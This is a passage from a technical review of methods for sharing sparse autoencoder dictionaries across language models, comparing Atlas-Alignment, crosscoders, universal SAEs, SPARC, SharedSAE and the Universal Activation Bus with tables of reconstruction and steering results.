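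A standard remedy is to penalise large weights. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, use a similar safeguard when rescaling activations, adding a small amount to the variance of every direction so that directions with little variance do not get excessive weight. Puri and colleagues tested only plain regression, so their result does not rule out general linear maps with such a safeguard. Chen and colleagues' stitches are also close to regression, and they worked with much more text. But their inputs were at most a few thousand activation entries, not 16,000 latents that are mostly zero.

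### Steering with mapped concepts

Puri and colleagues tested steering with ten concepts, such as gardening, video games and driving. For each one they picked between 4 and 34 atlas latents by their labels, mapped the query to the new model, and let the model continue 32 short prompts. GPT-4o mini judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. The score is

$$f = 100 \times \max_\lambda \frac{r_\lambda - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

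where $r_\lambda$ is the share of continuations that express the concept at steering strength $\lambda$, and $r_0$ is the share without steering. If steering raised the share from 4 to 52 per cent, $f$ would be 50.

Mapped queries scored about 24 in GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 3B, compared with under 2 for random directions. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 27 to 55 when used to steer a single layer and 85 when used to steer five layers at once.

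The team also compared mapped vectors with native ones computed directly in Llama from 136 to 171 example texts per concept. For a fair comparison, it built the mapped vectors from the same texts in the atlas instead of from labels. The last column below comes from the main experiment, which built its queries from labels.

| Llama layer | Native vector | Mapped vector, from the same texts | Mapped query, from labels |
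|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 27.2 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 42.6 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 46.5 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 54.5 |
| Mean | 37.8 | 32.2 | 41.6 |

On average, the mapped vectors scored 5.6 points below the native ones. The gap was 10 points in layer 12 and 14 points in layer 19, the two layers where native steering worked best, so a user who steers at the best layer loses more than 5.6 points. In layers 3 and 30 there was little or no loss.

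The queries from labels did at least as well as the mapped vectors from texts, and they beat the native vectors in three of the five layers. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, since random directions also scored a little higher in the main experiment. Still, this is good evidence that labels are enough to steer a model from another family, without example texts for the concept.

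In all three columns, a continuation can score well even if it is repetitive or makes little sense, because the score takes the best result over a range of strengths and counts only whether the concept appears. In one of the team's examples, a query for Reddit comments turned a joke into repeated statements that the speaker did not understand the joke.

### Finding a concept is easier than rebuilding an activation

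A transferred SAE gives a short list of active latents for every token of the larger model. The user can rebuild the activation from them, put it back into the model and measure what the dictionary misses. Atlas-Alignment instead starts from a concept the user has chosen, such as chess, and returns the units or direction that match it. It gives no sparse code for the new model, so it cannot list what the model represents at a given token. A user could compare an activation with all 16,000 mapped latents, but would get 16,000 scores and no way to select the few latents that together account for the activation. Gemma's own sparse code for the same text would show only what Gemma represents.

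Kim and colleagues' results show why a linear map can be good enough for search but too inaccurate to carry a dictionary. They fitted linear maps with a penalty on large weights between Llama 3.2 3B and nine other models. For four of these models, from the Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo 2 families, the mapped activation was closer to the correct one than to any of 4,095 others in about 99 per cent of cases, but the same maps explained only 35 to 44 per cent of the variance. Rebuilding an activation requires a map to preserve nearly all of its information, which is more than the map needs to tell the right text from the alternatives.

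For the other five models, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, the map found the right activation in less than 5 per cent of cases. The same models failed when Qwen replaced Llama as the reference. A linear map between model families therefore does not always work, and users could detect a failure with this quick test before doing any further work.

Chen and colleagues identify transfer between model families as a next step. In the master's thesis *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, Tedeschini built working hybrids from Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, but tested the hybrids' predictions rather than a transferred dictionary. Ognev and colleagues later used linear alignment to attach new models to a finished dictionary. This method kept only 67 to 69 per cent of a dedicated SAE's explained variance, far less than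 adapters trained for each model.

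## Can one dictionary be trained for several models at once?

Joint training builds one dictionary from several models' activations at the same time, which avoids having to connect separately developed spaces with a linear map. In most designs, each model gets its own encoder and decoder, but the models share the numbering of the latents. Latent 512, for example, has a separate direction in every model, and training pushes those directions to stand for the same thing.

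Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which differ in activation width, tokenizer and activation scale. Gemma's activations have 1,152 entries and the others' have 2,048, but separate encoders can easily map both widths to the same 32,768 latents. The tokenizers are harder to handle because they split text in different places, so one model's activations have no obvious counterparts in another. The typical length of an activation vector also differs between the models by a factor of about a thousand.

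### Matching tokens across tokenizers

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) matches the tokens of two models by comparing the text they stand for. Suppose one model has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm compares the next token from each model, finds that the texts differ, and adds tokens to the shorter text until both are "1989". It keeps only each model's activation at the last token of this text, where attention has already gathered information from the earlier tokens. The two activations form one training example.

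Ognev and colleagues extended the method to any number of models. Their version ignores differences in case and spacing, and it skips the rest of a passage if a window grows beyond 16 tokens. This happened nine times in about 11,500 passages of English web text, seven at words in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script and two at very long numbers. In 93 per cent of the windows, every model had a single token. Matching is therefore nearly trivial for English but would probably fail much more often on text in those scripts.

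The algorithm also skips special tokens, so a dictionary trained only on matched text is never trained on the markers between turns, where many of a chat model's distinctive latents activate.

### Crosscoders

The crosscoder, which researchers use to compare base and chat models, is the earliest of the joint designs. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, applied it mainly to the layers of one model, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses it to follow features through snapshots of a model's training. For several models $m$, it computes one list of latent values from all the activations together:

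$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_{\mathrm{enc}}^m x_m + b\Big)$$

Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's activation from $f$. Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder on an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss because it could store a feature once instead of once per layer, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. This work was preliminary, and neighbouring layers of one model probably have more in common than two unrelated models do.

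Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to train crosscoders on models with different architectures. One of their crosscoders, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, had 131,072 latents and was trained on 100 million matched activations, half from web text and half from conversations. To check the shared space, they took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the shared latents closest to it, and combined those latents' Qwen directions. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way. The original direction's cosine similarity to the nearest latent was only 0.38, so it was not simply one of the latents.

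Jiralerspong and Bricken mainly wanted to find what the two models do not share. An ordinary crosscoder is poor at this because a latent that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one model's. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also found that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and in unrelated contexts. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some latents for each model and cut their connections to the other. On artificial data with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but also produced more false positives.

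### Universal SAEs

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a joint dictionary for three image models: DINOv2, which learns from images alone, SigLIP, which learns from images with captions, and ViT, an image classifier. At each training step, they pick one model $i$ at random. Its encoder produces the latent values, and every model's decoder has to rebuild its own activation from them:

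$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{i}(x_i - b_i)\big), \qquad \hat{x}_j = D^{j} z \quad \text{for every model } j$$

This is cheaper than running every encoder at every step. It also means that each encoder learns to work without the others.

The dictionary had 6,144 latents, and more than 1,000 of them fired about equally often in all three models. But when a latent fired in one model, it fired in all three on the same image patch only about 27 to 34 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The latents that contributed most to reconstruction fired together across models more often. Between 23 and 38 per cent of the directions had a counterpart in a separately trained SAE, at a fairly loose cosine similarity threshold of 0.5.

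### SPARC

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces all the models to use the same latents. It sums the encoders' outputs, applies TopK once to the sum, and uses the selected latents for every model. Each model keeps its own values for these latents, because one model may need a larger value than another. The loss also includes a cross-reconstruction term, which penalizes errors in reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' latent values.

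SPARC was tested on DINOv2 and on the image and caption encoders of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. For each latent and encoder, object labels were counted across the 50 test images where the latent had its highest values. The score measures how much these counts overlap between encoders, where 1 means identical. SPARC scored 0.80 and a universal SAE scored 0.22. SPARC's score fell only to 0.73 without the cross-reconstruction term, but to 0.26 when each encoder chose its own latents.

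The common selection was therefore the main reason for the high score, and it also makes the test easier. A latent can be above zero only on images where the joint selection includes it, so the top 50 images for all three encoders come from the same pool. The comparison doesn't show whether one encoder would select the same latents by itself.

### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE combines SPARC's common selection with training for use by a single model. Each model's encoder first computes a list of latent values $a_m$, as in an ordinary TopK SAE before the selection. These values are the model's votes. Before adding them up, the method divides each model's list by its own length. For example, take two models and three latents, with TopK keeping only one:

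| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw values | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Model B, raw values | 800 | 0 | 600 |
| Sum of raw values | 800 | 4 | 603 |
| Model A, divided by 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Model B, divided by 1,000 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum of normalised values | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The raw sum selects latent 1, which is useless for model A. The normalised sum selects latent 3, which both models use. Normalisation affects only the selection, so model A keeps its original value of 3 and model B keeps its original value of 600.

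In half of the training steps, the method skips the joint vote and lets one randomly chosen model $u$ select the latents for everyone:

$$I = \begin{cases} \mathrm{TopK}_k\Big(\sum_m a_m / \lVert a_m\rVert\Big) & \text{with probability } \tfrac12 \\[4pt] \mathrm{TopK}_k(a_u) & \text{with probability } \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

Each decoder then rebuilds its own model's activation from that model's values for the latents in $I$. It also has to rebuild the activation from every other model's values. For this, the method rescales the values by the ratio of the two models' lengths. In the example the ratio is 1,000 / 5 = 200, so model A's value of 3 becomes 600, exactly what model B's decoder expects. With $N$ models, and $e$ for the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation, training minimises

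$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_m e(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'} e(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m\to m'})$$

plus a small term that revives dead latents. Here $\hat{x}_{m\to m'}$ is the reconstruction of model $m'$ from model $m$'s values.

### What each part contributes

Ognev and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time in a smaller version of the experiment, with 800,000 text positions and 256 active latents:

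| Part | Measure | With the part | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised votes | Gemma's share of the total vote | 25% | 93% |
| Selection by one model in half the steps | Gemma's score when it selects alone | 0.727 | 0.155 |
| Cross-reconstruction loss | FVE when decoding one model's values into another | 0.602 | 0.042 |
| Rescaling between models | FVE when decoding one model's values into another | 0.602 | −42 |

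Some of these failures would be easy to miss. Without normalised votes, the average reconstruction hardly changed, because Gemma did well and the other three models each got slightly worse. Removing the cross-reconstruction loss also left each model's own reconstruction almost as good. The median correlation between the models' values for the same latent fell from 0.87 in the full method to 0.70, so a common selection of latents produces a good deal of agreement even without this loss.

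Rescaling is essential in training but awkward in use, because it requires the length of the other model's values for the same token. A fixed scale learned for each model avoids this but reduces the FVE between models from 0.602 to 0.545. Rebuilding a model from its own values needs no rescaling.

### Four models in one dictionary

For the main comparison, the team gave every system the same training text, number of active latents and limit on passes as the dedicated SAEs. The table shows averages over the four models. "Joint" means all four models select the latents together, and "alone" means only the model under study runs.

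| | FVE, joint | FVE, alone | FVE from another model's values | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dedicated SAEs | – | 0.831 | – | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.760 | 0.640 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.663 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 (no separate version) | – | – | 0.882 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6 per cent of the dedicated SAEs' FVE, and the gap in loss recovered is only 0.006. It leaves 19.7 per cent of the variation unexplained, about a sixth more than the dedicated SAEs' 16.9 per cent. The team also measured how far each reconstruction shifts the model's next-word probabilities, using a divergence that is 0 when nothing changes. The average was 0.330 for SharedSAE and 0.274 for the dedicated SAEs. For Qwen3 it was 0.309 and 0.186, so a user who studies only Qwen3 loses more by using SharedSAE than the averages suggest.

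The paper also reports that, on three of the four models, SharedSAE recovers more loss than dedicated SAEs trained for eight passes. But SharedSAE's scores in that comparison are the same as those of its fully trained version, so it seems to have been trained for longer than the dedicated SAEs.

Latent values from one model work well in another. The team selected latents using one model alone, then decoded that model's values with another model's decoder, using one fixed scale for each pair of models. This recovered 0.94 of the loss on average, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 with the second model's own values. But the shift in next-word probabilities roughly doubled.

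Good reconstruction is of little use unless each latent responds to similar text in every model. Each of the four models independently selected 128 latents per token, and on average 59 were common to all four. A latent's values in two models had a median correlation of 0.79. The median was 0.43 when the latents of separately trained SAEs were matched after training, and 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds. Training directly rewards this agreement, so some of it is expected, but it remained high (0.72) on Wikipedia text outside the training set. A separate test is needed to show whether one label fits a latent in all four models.

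The scores of the rival designs deserve some caution. Ognev and colleagues adapted two image methods, the universal SAE and SPARC, to language models, and had to write their own version of the universal SAE. In their tests it reconstructed better than SPARC, the reverse of what Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues reported for images. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both on images and also found that the universal SAE is better at rebuilding a model's values from those same values (0.61 against 0.55), while SPARC is better at rebuilding them from another model's (0.41 against 0.20). In all three papers, the team's own design comes out ahead on the measure the team emphasises.

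### Why some designs need every model

A drawback of the crosscoder is that a researcher who only wants to interpret Llama must also run Qwen, OLMo and Gemma on the same text, because each latent's value depends on all the models. Suppose two models contribute 2.0 and 2.5 to a latent whose bias is −3. With both models, the latent's value is 1.5. With only the first, the total is −1, which ReLU sets to zero, so the latent does not fire.

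In SPARC, each model has its own latent values, but the decoders are trained on a set of latents selected jointly across all the models. When the latents are selected from one model alone, the set is partly different, and that model's decoder has to reconstruct the activation from combinations that were rare in training. Gemma's FVE fell from 0.631 to 0.251 with this change, while the other three models lost only 0.02 to 0.04. The different selection can't fully explain Gemma's drop, because Gemma's own selection matched 64 per cent of the joint one, compared with 59 per cent for OLMo, which lost very little.

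The universal SAE does not have this problem, because only one encoder runs at each training step. SharedSAE avoids it by training with both kinds of selection. Three of its four models score slightly higher alone, probably because the selection can then favour the latents that best suit that model.

### Is the dedicated reference strong enough?

The 96.6 per cent is a share of what the dedicated SAEs achieved when trained on 3.9 million positions, a tiny fraction of the text used for a Gemma Scope SAE. Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 25 times as many positions for two models. The dedicated SAEs gained at most 0.005 in FVE from the last doubling of training, which shows that they had learned what they could from that text, but not how well they would do with more.

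More training data could either widen or narrow the gap between SharedSAE and dedicated SAEs. It could widen because a joint dictionary learns from four models' activations at each position, which helps when text is scarce. A shared dictionary showed this kind of benefit on artificial data with 512 known concepts, where it recovered more of the concepts than separate SAEs did, especially for the narrowest model. But SharedSAE kept a smaller share of the dedicated FVE with 800,000 positions (94.5 per cent) than with 3.9 million, which suggests that the gap could narrow with more data, although other settings changed as well. Nobody has run the comparison at the scale of a public suite, and all four models are small base models tested on English at one layer each.

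Joint training does not make the dictionary smaller either. SharedSAE has about 478 million parameters for the four models, the same as four dedicated SAEs of equal width, because every model still has a full encoder and decoder. Training probably takes more computation too. With cross-reconstruction, each of the four decoders processes four sets of values, so a step takes 4 encoder passes and 16 decoder passes, compared with 4 of each for four dedicated SAEs. If every pass took the same amount of computation, joint training would need 2.5 times as much per step. The full run took only about four hours on one graphics processor, so the extra computation is minor at this scale.

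For the four founding models, sharing a dictionary could therefore save only labelling work, because it needs one set of 32,768 labels instead of four. Any saving in training has to come from models that join later.

### A decoder with the same directions for every model

SharedSAE still gives latent 512 a different direction in each model. Zhu and Luo wanted the directions themselves to be the same. They multiply each model's activations by a fixed random matrix, which gives them all 768 entries, and pass them through one encoder with 6,144 latents, of which 32 can be active. A learned gate $g$ then divides each latent's value between a decoder that all the models share and a private decoder for each model:

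$$\hat{x}'_m = (z_m \odot g)\,D^{\mathrm{shared}} + (z_m \odot (1-g))\,D_m^{\mathrm{private}}$$

Here $\hat{x}'_m$ is the reconstruction of the activation after the random projection, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If a latent's gate is 0.9, nine tenths of its value goes to the shared decoder. Training rewards accurate reconstruction both in total and from the shared part alone, which keeps the private decoders from doing most of the reconstruction. A further term rewards similar shared values across models for the same image.

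On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, this gated-bottleneck SAE explained 60 per cent of the variance in total and 54 per cent with the shared decoder alone. Ordinary SAEs explained 71 per cent. Zhu and Luo compare the 54 per cent with the much lower scores of universal SAEs and SPARC for rebuilding one model's activations from another's. That task is harder, because the 54 per cent comes from rebuilding a model's activations from those same activations.

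A common decoder also does not guarantee that the models will share a latent for each concept. Suppose that after the random projection, "dog" points along (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in another. A single latent with decoder direction (0.71, 0.71) can capture only half of the squared length of "dog" in either model. Two latents, one for each model, would capture both directions perfectly, but the models would not share a latent for "dog".

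Zhu and Luo tested for this by rebuilding an image from one model with the shared decoder and searching for the same image among another model's reconstructions. With four models and 5,000 images, the right image came first about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.02 per cent by chance, and was in the top 50 about 21 per cent of the time. The models have something in common in this space, but far too little to identify most images.

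The team also reused the dictionary on CLIP's image encoder, which was not used in the original training. They froze the encoder, gate and shared decoder, replaced the random projection with a trainable linear map, and trained a new private decoder. After four or five passes over the data, the system explained 83 per cent of the variance, which is surprisingly high given that it explained only 60 per cent for the models it was originally trained on. The paper does not specify whether the score was measured on CLIP's activations or on the output of the trainable map. If it was the output, training could raise the score simply by making that output easier to reconstruct.

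The shared decoder alone explained 48 to 50 per cent of the variance. Explaining the remaining third or so required the private decoder, whose directions are new and so have no labels.

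## Can a model released later join a finished dictionary?

How much work a shared dictionary saves depends on the models released later. If each one required another round of joint training, the latents would change and someone would have to test every label again. Zhu and Luo had to add unlabelled directions when they attached CLIP. Two projects from 2026 attach language models without such additions. Ognev and colleagues train a new encoder and decoder for each model that joins SharedSAE. Kim and colleagues train a much smaller adapter that maps into a space common to all models, and they apply a single SAE there.

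### Learning the old latents from the original models

SharedSAE gives every model its own encoder and decoder, so a new model has no common set of directions to copy. The numbering, the labels and the original models' encoders and decoders all stay fixed. Ognev and colleagues attach a new model in four steps:

1. They run the new model over the text that the original models processed and match its tokens to the stored pieces of text. Training skips any piece that the new tokenizer cannot match.
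2. For each piece, the original models jointly select 128 latents.
3. The new encoder computes values for those latents, and the new decoder rebuilds the new model's activation from them. Training changes only this encoder, this decoder and their biases.
4. In half of the training steps, the new model selects the latents by itself.

The original models' selections tie each latent number to its old meaning. For example, if those models select latent 512 only on legal terms, the new decoder can use it only on those terms during the guided steps. The decoder therefore learns a direction for latent 512 that the new model's activations share on that kind of text.

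The fourth step is for users who want to run the new model alone. When Qwen3.5-2B selected its own latents, its FVE was 0.779 with this step and only 0.349 without it. A likely reason is that guided training ignores every latent the original models did not select. Suppose they select latent 1 for a token, and the new encoder gives latent 1 the value 5 and latent 2 the value 9. The loss does not depend on the 9, so training does not correct it. When the model runs alone, TopK selects latent 2 over latent 1, which makes the reconstruction inaccurate.

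Attaching a model this way takes about as much training as a small dedicated SAE. If activations have 2,048 entries, the new encoder and decoder contain about 134 million weights, the same as a dedicated SAE with 32,768 latents. Training them also takes millions of text positions. At this scale, the runs for the four original models took 45 to 49 minutes each on one graphics processor.

### Results for seven models

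Ognev and colleagues first left out each of their four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and then attached the one they had left out. They also attached three more models to a dictionary trained on all four. The table compares each attached model, working alone, with its own dedicated SAE. The last column is calculated from the FVE of dedicated SAEs that were trained until they stopped improving.

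| Attached model | Share of dedicated FVE | Share of fully trained dedicated FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B (left out) | 0.973 | 0.946 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (left out) | 0.982 | 0.953 |
| OLMo 2 1B (left out) | 0.976 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 3 1B (left out) | 0.984 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.972 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.006 | – |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 1.010 | – |

Judging from the published numbers, the dedicated SAEs behind the first four shares had only eight passes over the text, the same as the attached encoders and decoders. That comparison is fair for equal training, but somebody deciding whether to train a dedicated SAE would probably train it fully, and against fully trained SAEs the average share falls from 0.979 to 0.948. The two shares above 1 probably also come from dedicated SAEs that were still improving. They show that attachment did no worse than dedicated training at this training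 length, not that it beats the best dedicated SAE.

Qwen3.5-2B is the hardest architectural test because three of every four blocks use linear attention, which needs less compute than the standard attention in the original four models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is an easier case because its base version was already in the dictionary. Hunyuan-1.8B comes from Tencent, which made none of the original models. The SharedSAE paper says Hunyuan was released after the dictionary was trained, but it cites a 2025 release for the model and lists training software from 2026, so Hunyuan was new to the dictionary but probably not released after it.

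Models lost very little by joining late instead of taking part from the start. When the original models selected the latents, the four left-out models kept 98 to 99.7 per cent of the FVE they had in a dictionary trained on all four. Their latent values were also as strongly correlated with the other models' values as in joint training.

### Three ways to attach Gemma

Ognev and colleagues compared their method with two that need less compute, using the same frozen dictionary. One is decoder-only attachment, in which the new model gets no encoder. An original model processes the text to produce the latent values, and a new decoder maps them to the new model's activations. Rui Wu and Tong Che use this method in a reference atlas for auditing models. The latents show what the original model represents, and the user has to run that model as well as the new one.

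The other method is linear alignment. One linear map converts the new model's activations into Qwen3's space, Qwen3's encoder and decoder process them, and a second map converts the result back to the new model's space.

| Route | Gemma 3 1B, share of dedicated FVE | Qwen3.5-2B, share of dedicated FVE | Gemma's median correlation with original models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder and decoder | 0.984 | 0.972 | 0.785 |
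| Decoder only | 0.795 | 0.881 | – |
| Linear alignment | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.722 |

Puri and colleagues designed Atlas-Alignment to find and steer concepts, not to rebuild activations, so linear alignment's low reconstruction score does not count against it. The last column supports that use, because linear alignment still activated Gemma's latents in nearly the right places. Much of the loss probably comes from the maps themselves, since a linear map between the four original models, without any SAE, explained only 61 per cent of the variance on average.

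### The Universal Activation Bus

Kim and colleagues call their system the Universal Activation Bus, after the shared channel that connects the parts of a computer. It has a common space of 3,072 dimensions, and each model needs only a linear map into this space and another one out of it. An activation $x$ from model $m$ becomes a shared vector $z$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \Phi^{\mathrm{in}}\big(A_m^{\mathrm{enc}} N_m(x)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = N_m^{-1}\big(A_m^{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Phi^{\mathrm{out}}(z)\big)$$

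$N_m$ rescales the activation so that all directions have roughly equal variance. The two matrices $A_m$ are the model's adapter pair. $\Phi^{\mathrm{in}}$ and $\Phi^{\mathrm{out}}$ are small networks that all models share.

The team trained the system on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B, using activations from halfway through each model. Training rewards three things: rebuilding each model's activation from its own shared vector, rebuilding it from the other models' vectors, and placing vectors for the same text close together. Then the team froze everything and attached OLMo 2 7B by training only its adapter pair to minimise

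$$\big\lVert N_u(\hat{x}_u)-N_u(x_u)\big\rVert^2 + \big\lVert z_u - \bar{z}\big\rVert^2$$

averaged over the text. Here $u$ is the new model and $\bar{z}$ is the average of the four original models' shared vectors for the same text. OLMo's adapter pair has about 25 million weights, whereas a dedicated SAE with 32,768 latents would need about 268 million.

### One SAE for every model on the Bus

Kim and colleagues trained one TopK SAE on 400,000 shared vectors, drawn equally from the four original models. It has 32,768 latents, 32 of which can be active at once. Unlike in SharedSAE, each latent has one direction for all the models, so attaching a model does not change the SAE.

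To see whether the models use the same latents, the team divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either. The ratio was 0.59 to 0.61 for pairs of original models and 0.60 to 0.61 for pairs that included OLMo, which the SAE had never seen. A ratio of 0.6 means the two models share 24 of their 32 active latents. The training objective encourages this agreement because it pulls OLMo's vectors towards the average of the others, but the overlap held on new text.

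The shared SAE is noticeably less accurate than SAEs trained separately on each model. The table gives the increase in next-word loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Model | Shared SAE | Dedicated SAE | Activation set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.268 | 0.090 | 4.823 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.349 | 0.061 | 6.794 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 | 6.579 |
| Falcon3 3B | 0.189 | 0.082 | 8.682 |
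| OLMo 2 7B (attached later) | 0.398 | 0.128 | 4.485 |

Kim and colleagues summarise these figures as 94 to 99 per cent of the dedicated SAE's usefulness, with the zero activation as the baseline. As with loss recovered, almost any SAE looks good against such a bad baseline. Compared directly, the shared SAE raised the loss 2.3 to 5.7 times as much as the dedicated one. Some of the gap may be due to the amount of training data. The shared SAE was trained on only 100,000 vectors from each model, while each dedicated SAE was apparently trained on 400,000 from its own.

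### How much text, and how wide a model?

OLMo needed very little text to join. With 10,000 positions, a search of another model's shared vectors ranked the vector for the same text first 99.6 per cent of the time, and using 100,000 positions brought no real improvement. With 3,000 positions, the search ranked the correct vector first about 89 per cent of the time, and OLMo's reconstruction was worse than using the mean activation.

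SharedSAE would probably need more than 10,000 positions, because it has to learn a separate direction for every latent. One of its latents, which fires on the word "free", is active about 50 times in 100,000 tokens, so it would fire about five times in 10,000 positions.

OLMo's activations lose much more in the shared space than the original models' do. Its FVE after a round trip, without the SAE, was 0.734, compared with at least 0.98 for the other four. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because OLMo's activations have 4,096 entries and the shared space has only 3,072. The sizes fit this explanation closely. If all directions have equal variance and only 3,072 can pass through, the reconstruction can keep about 3,072 divided by the model's number of entries:

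| Attached model | Entries per activation | 3,072 / entries | Measured FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 3,072 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.86 | 0.833 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.60 | 0.591 |

This limit is approximate because the rescaling makes the variances only roughly equal. OLMo reached 0.769 when it was included in training from the start.

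The FVE probably overstates the damage, because the rescaling makes minor directions count as much as major ones. The round trip raised OLMo's next-word loss by only 0.043. Still, anyone building such a space has to choose its width before knowing how wide later models will be.

### Five of nine candidates failed

All of these results come from models that Kim and colleagues selected before training the Bus. To choose among nine candidates, they used linear maps to and from Llama 3.2 3B, fitted on 40,000 text positions. They kept only the candidates whose map identified the right text among 4,096 at least 90 per cent of the time; the others scored at most 5 per cent.

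| Candidate | Right text found first | FVE, candidate to Llama | FVE, Llama to candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.6% | 0.356 | 0.408 |
| Falcon3 3B | 99.3% | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 98.9% | 0.444 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.6% | 0.380 | 0.400 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 4.7% | −0.102 | −0.060 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6% | −0.052 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | −0.030 | 0.180 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0% | −0.040 | 0.100 |
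| Apertus 8B | 0.1% | −1.334 | 0.300 |

More than half of the candidates failed, including models from Google, Microsoft and Mistral, which seriously limits the economic case. The near-perfect retrieval on the Bus comes from models chosen because a linear map already worked for them. The team later attached ten more checkpoints, but all belong to the four original model families. OLMo is therefore the only model from another family in the main tests of attachment.

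### Why did they fail?

Kim and colleagues give no cause, but the tokenizer is one candidate. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) mapped the final activations of one model into another and generated text with the second model's output layer. Across 23 pairs of larger models, text quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers produced the same token at the same position. Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B had low token agreement with models from other families and failed in every such pairing.

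Tokenizers do not fully explain which mappings work, though. Mapping Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B worked and the reverse failed, even though token agreement is the same in both directions. Apertus, the worst candidate on the Bus, worked as the receiving model for Qwen2.5-7B. Counting matches by position may also exaggerate the differences between tokenizers, because one extra token shifts all the later ones. In SharedSAE's English text, Gemma's tokens usually matched the other models' one for one.

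It is also unclear how far results from the last layer apply to middle layers. Gorbett and Jana got 0 per cent accuracy on multiple-choice questions when they mapped middle layers between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. But they seem to have sent the mapped activations straight to the output layer, which normally receives only last-layer activations. Kim and colleagues passed translated middle-layer activations through the receiving model's remaining layers, and the next word matched that model's own prediction 72 to 88 per cent of the time. Their test was easier, because they replaced only the activation at the last position and left the rest of the context intact.

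The test may partly explain these failures. All five failed candidates had a negative FVE when mapped to Llama, meaning the map did worse than always predicting the mean. Yet Llama's activations predicted Apertus's almost as well as they predicted OLMo's. A few extreme values in Apertus's activations could cause this by distorting the map from Apertus to Llama but not the reverse map.

A coarser test gives a different list of failures. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, and then compares the directions for ten kinds of content or behaviour, such as refusal and sentiment. The directions in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, while Gemma's similarity to them was only 0.19. Mistral 7B therefore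 passes this test of matching broad behaviours, although it fails when the task is to find an exact text. The Phi result is harder to compare because this test used Phi-4 instead of Phi-3.5-mini.

Gemma 3 4B fails both tests, yet SharedSAE attached Gemma 3 1B with 0.984 of its dedicated SAE's performance. Even linear alignment worked about as well for that Gemma model as for Qwen3.5. The model size and layer were different, so this does not show that Gemma 3 4B would also work, but failing a linear test evidently does not rule out success with a trained encoder and decoder. Ognev and colleagues did not try attaching any of the five rejected checkpoints, which would test this directly.

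### Above 10 billion parameters

SharedSAE's largest attached model has about 2 billion parameters, and Puri and colleagues stopped at 8 billion. The Bus includes larger models, Falcon3-10B and Qwen3-14B. Both scored at least 99.9 per cent on retrieval, but the shared space was built partly from models in the same families. Kim and colleagues tested the shared SAE only on the four original models and OLMo.

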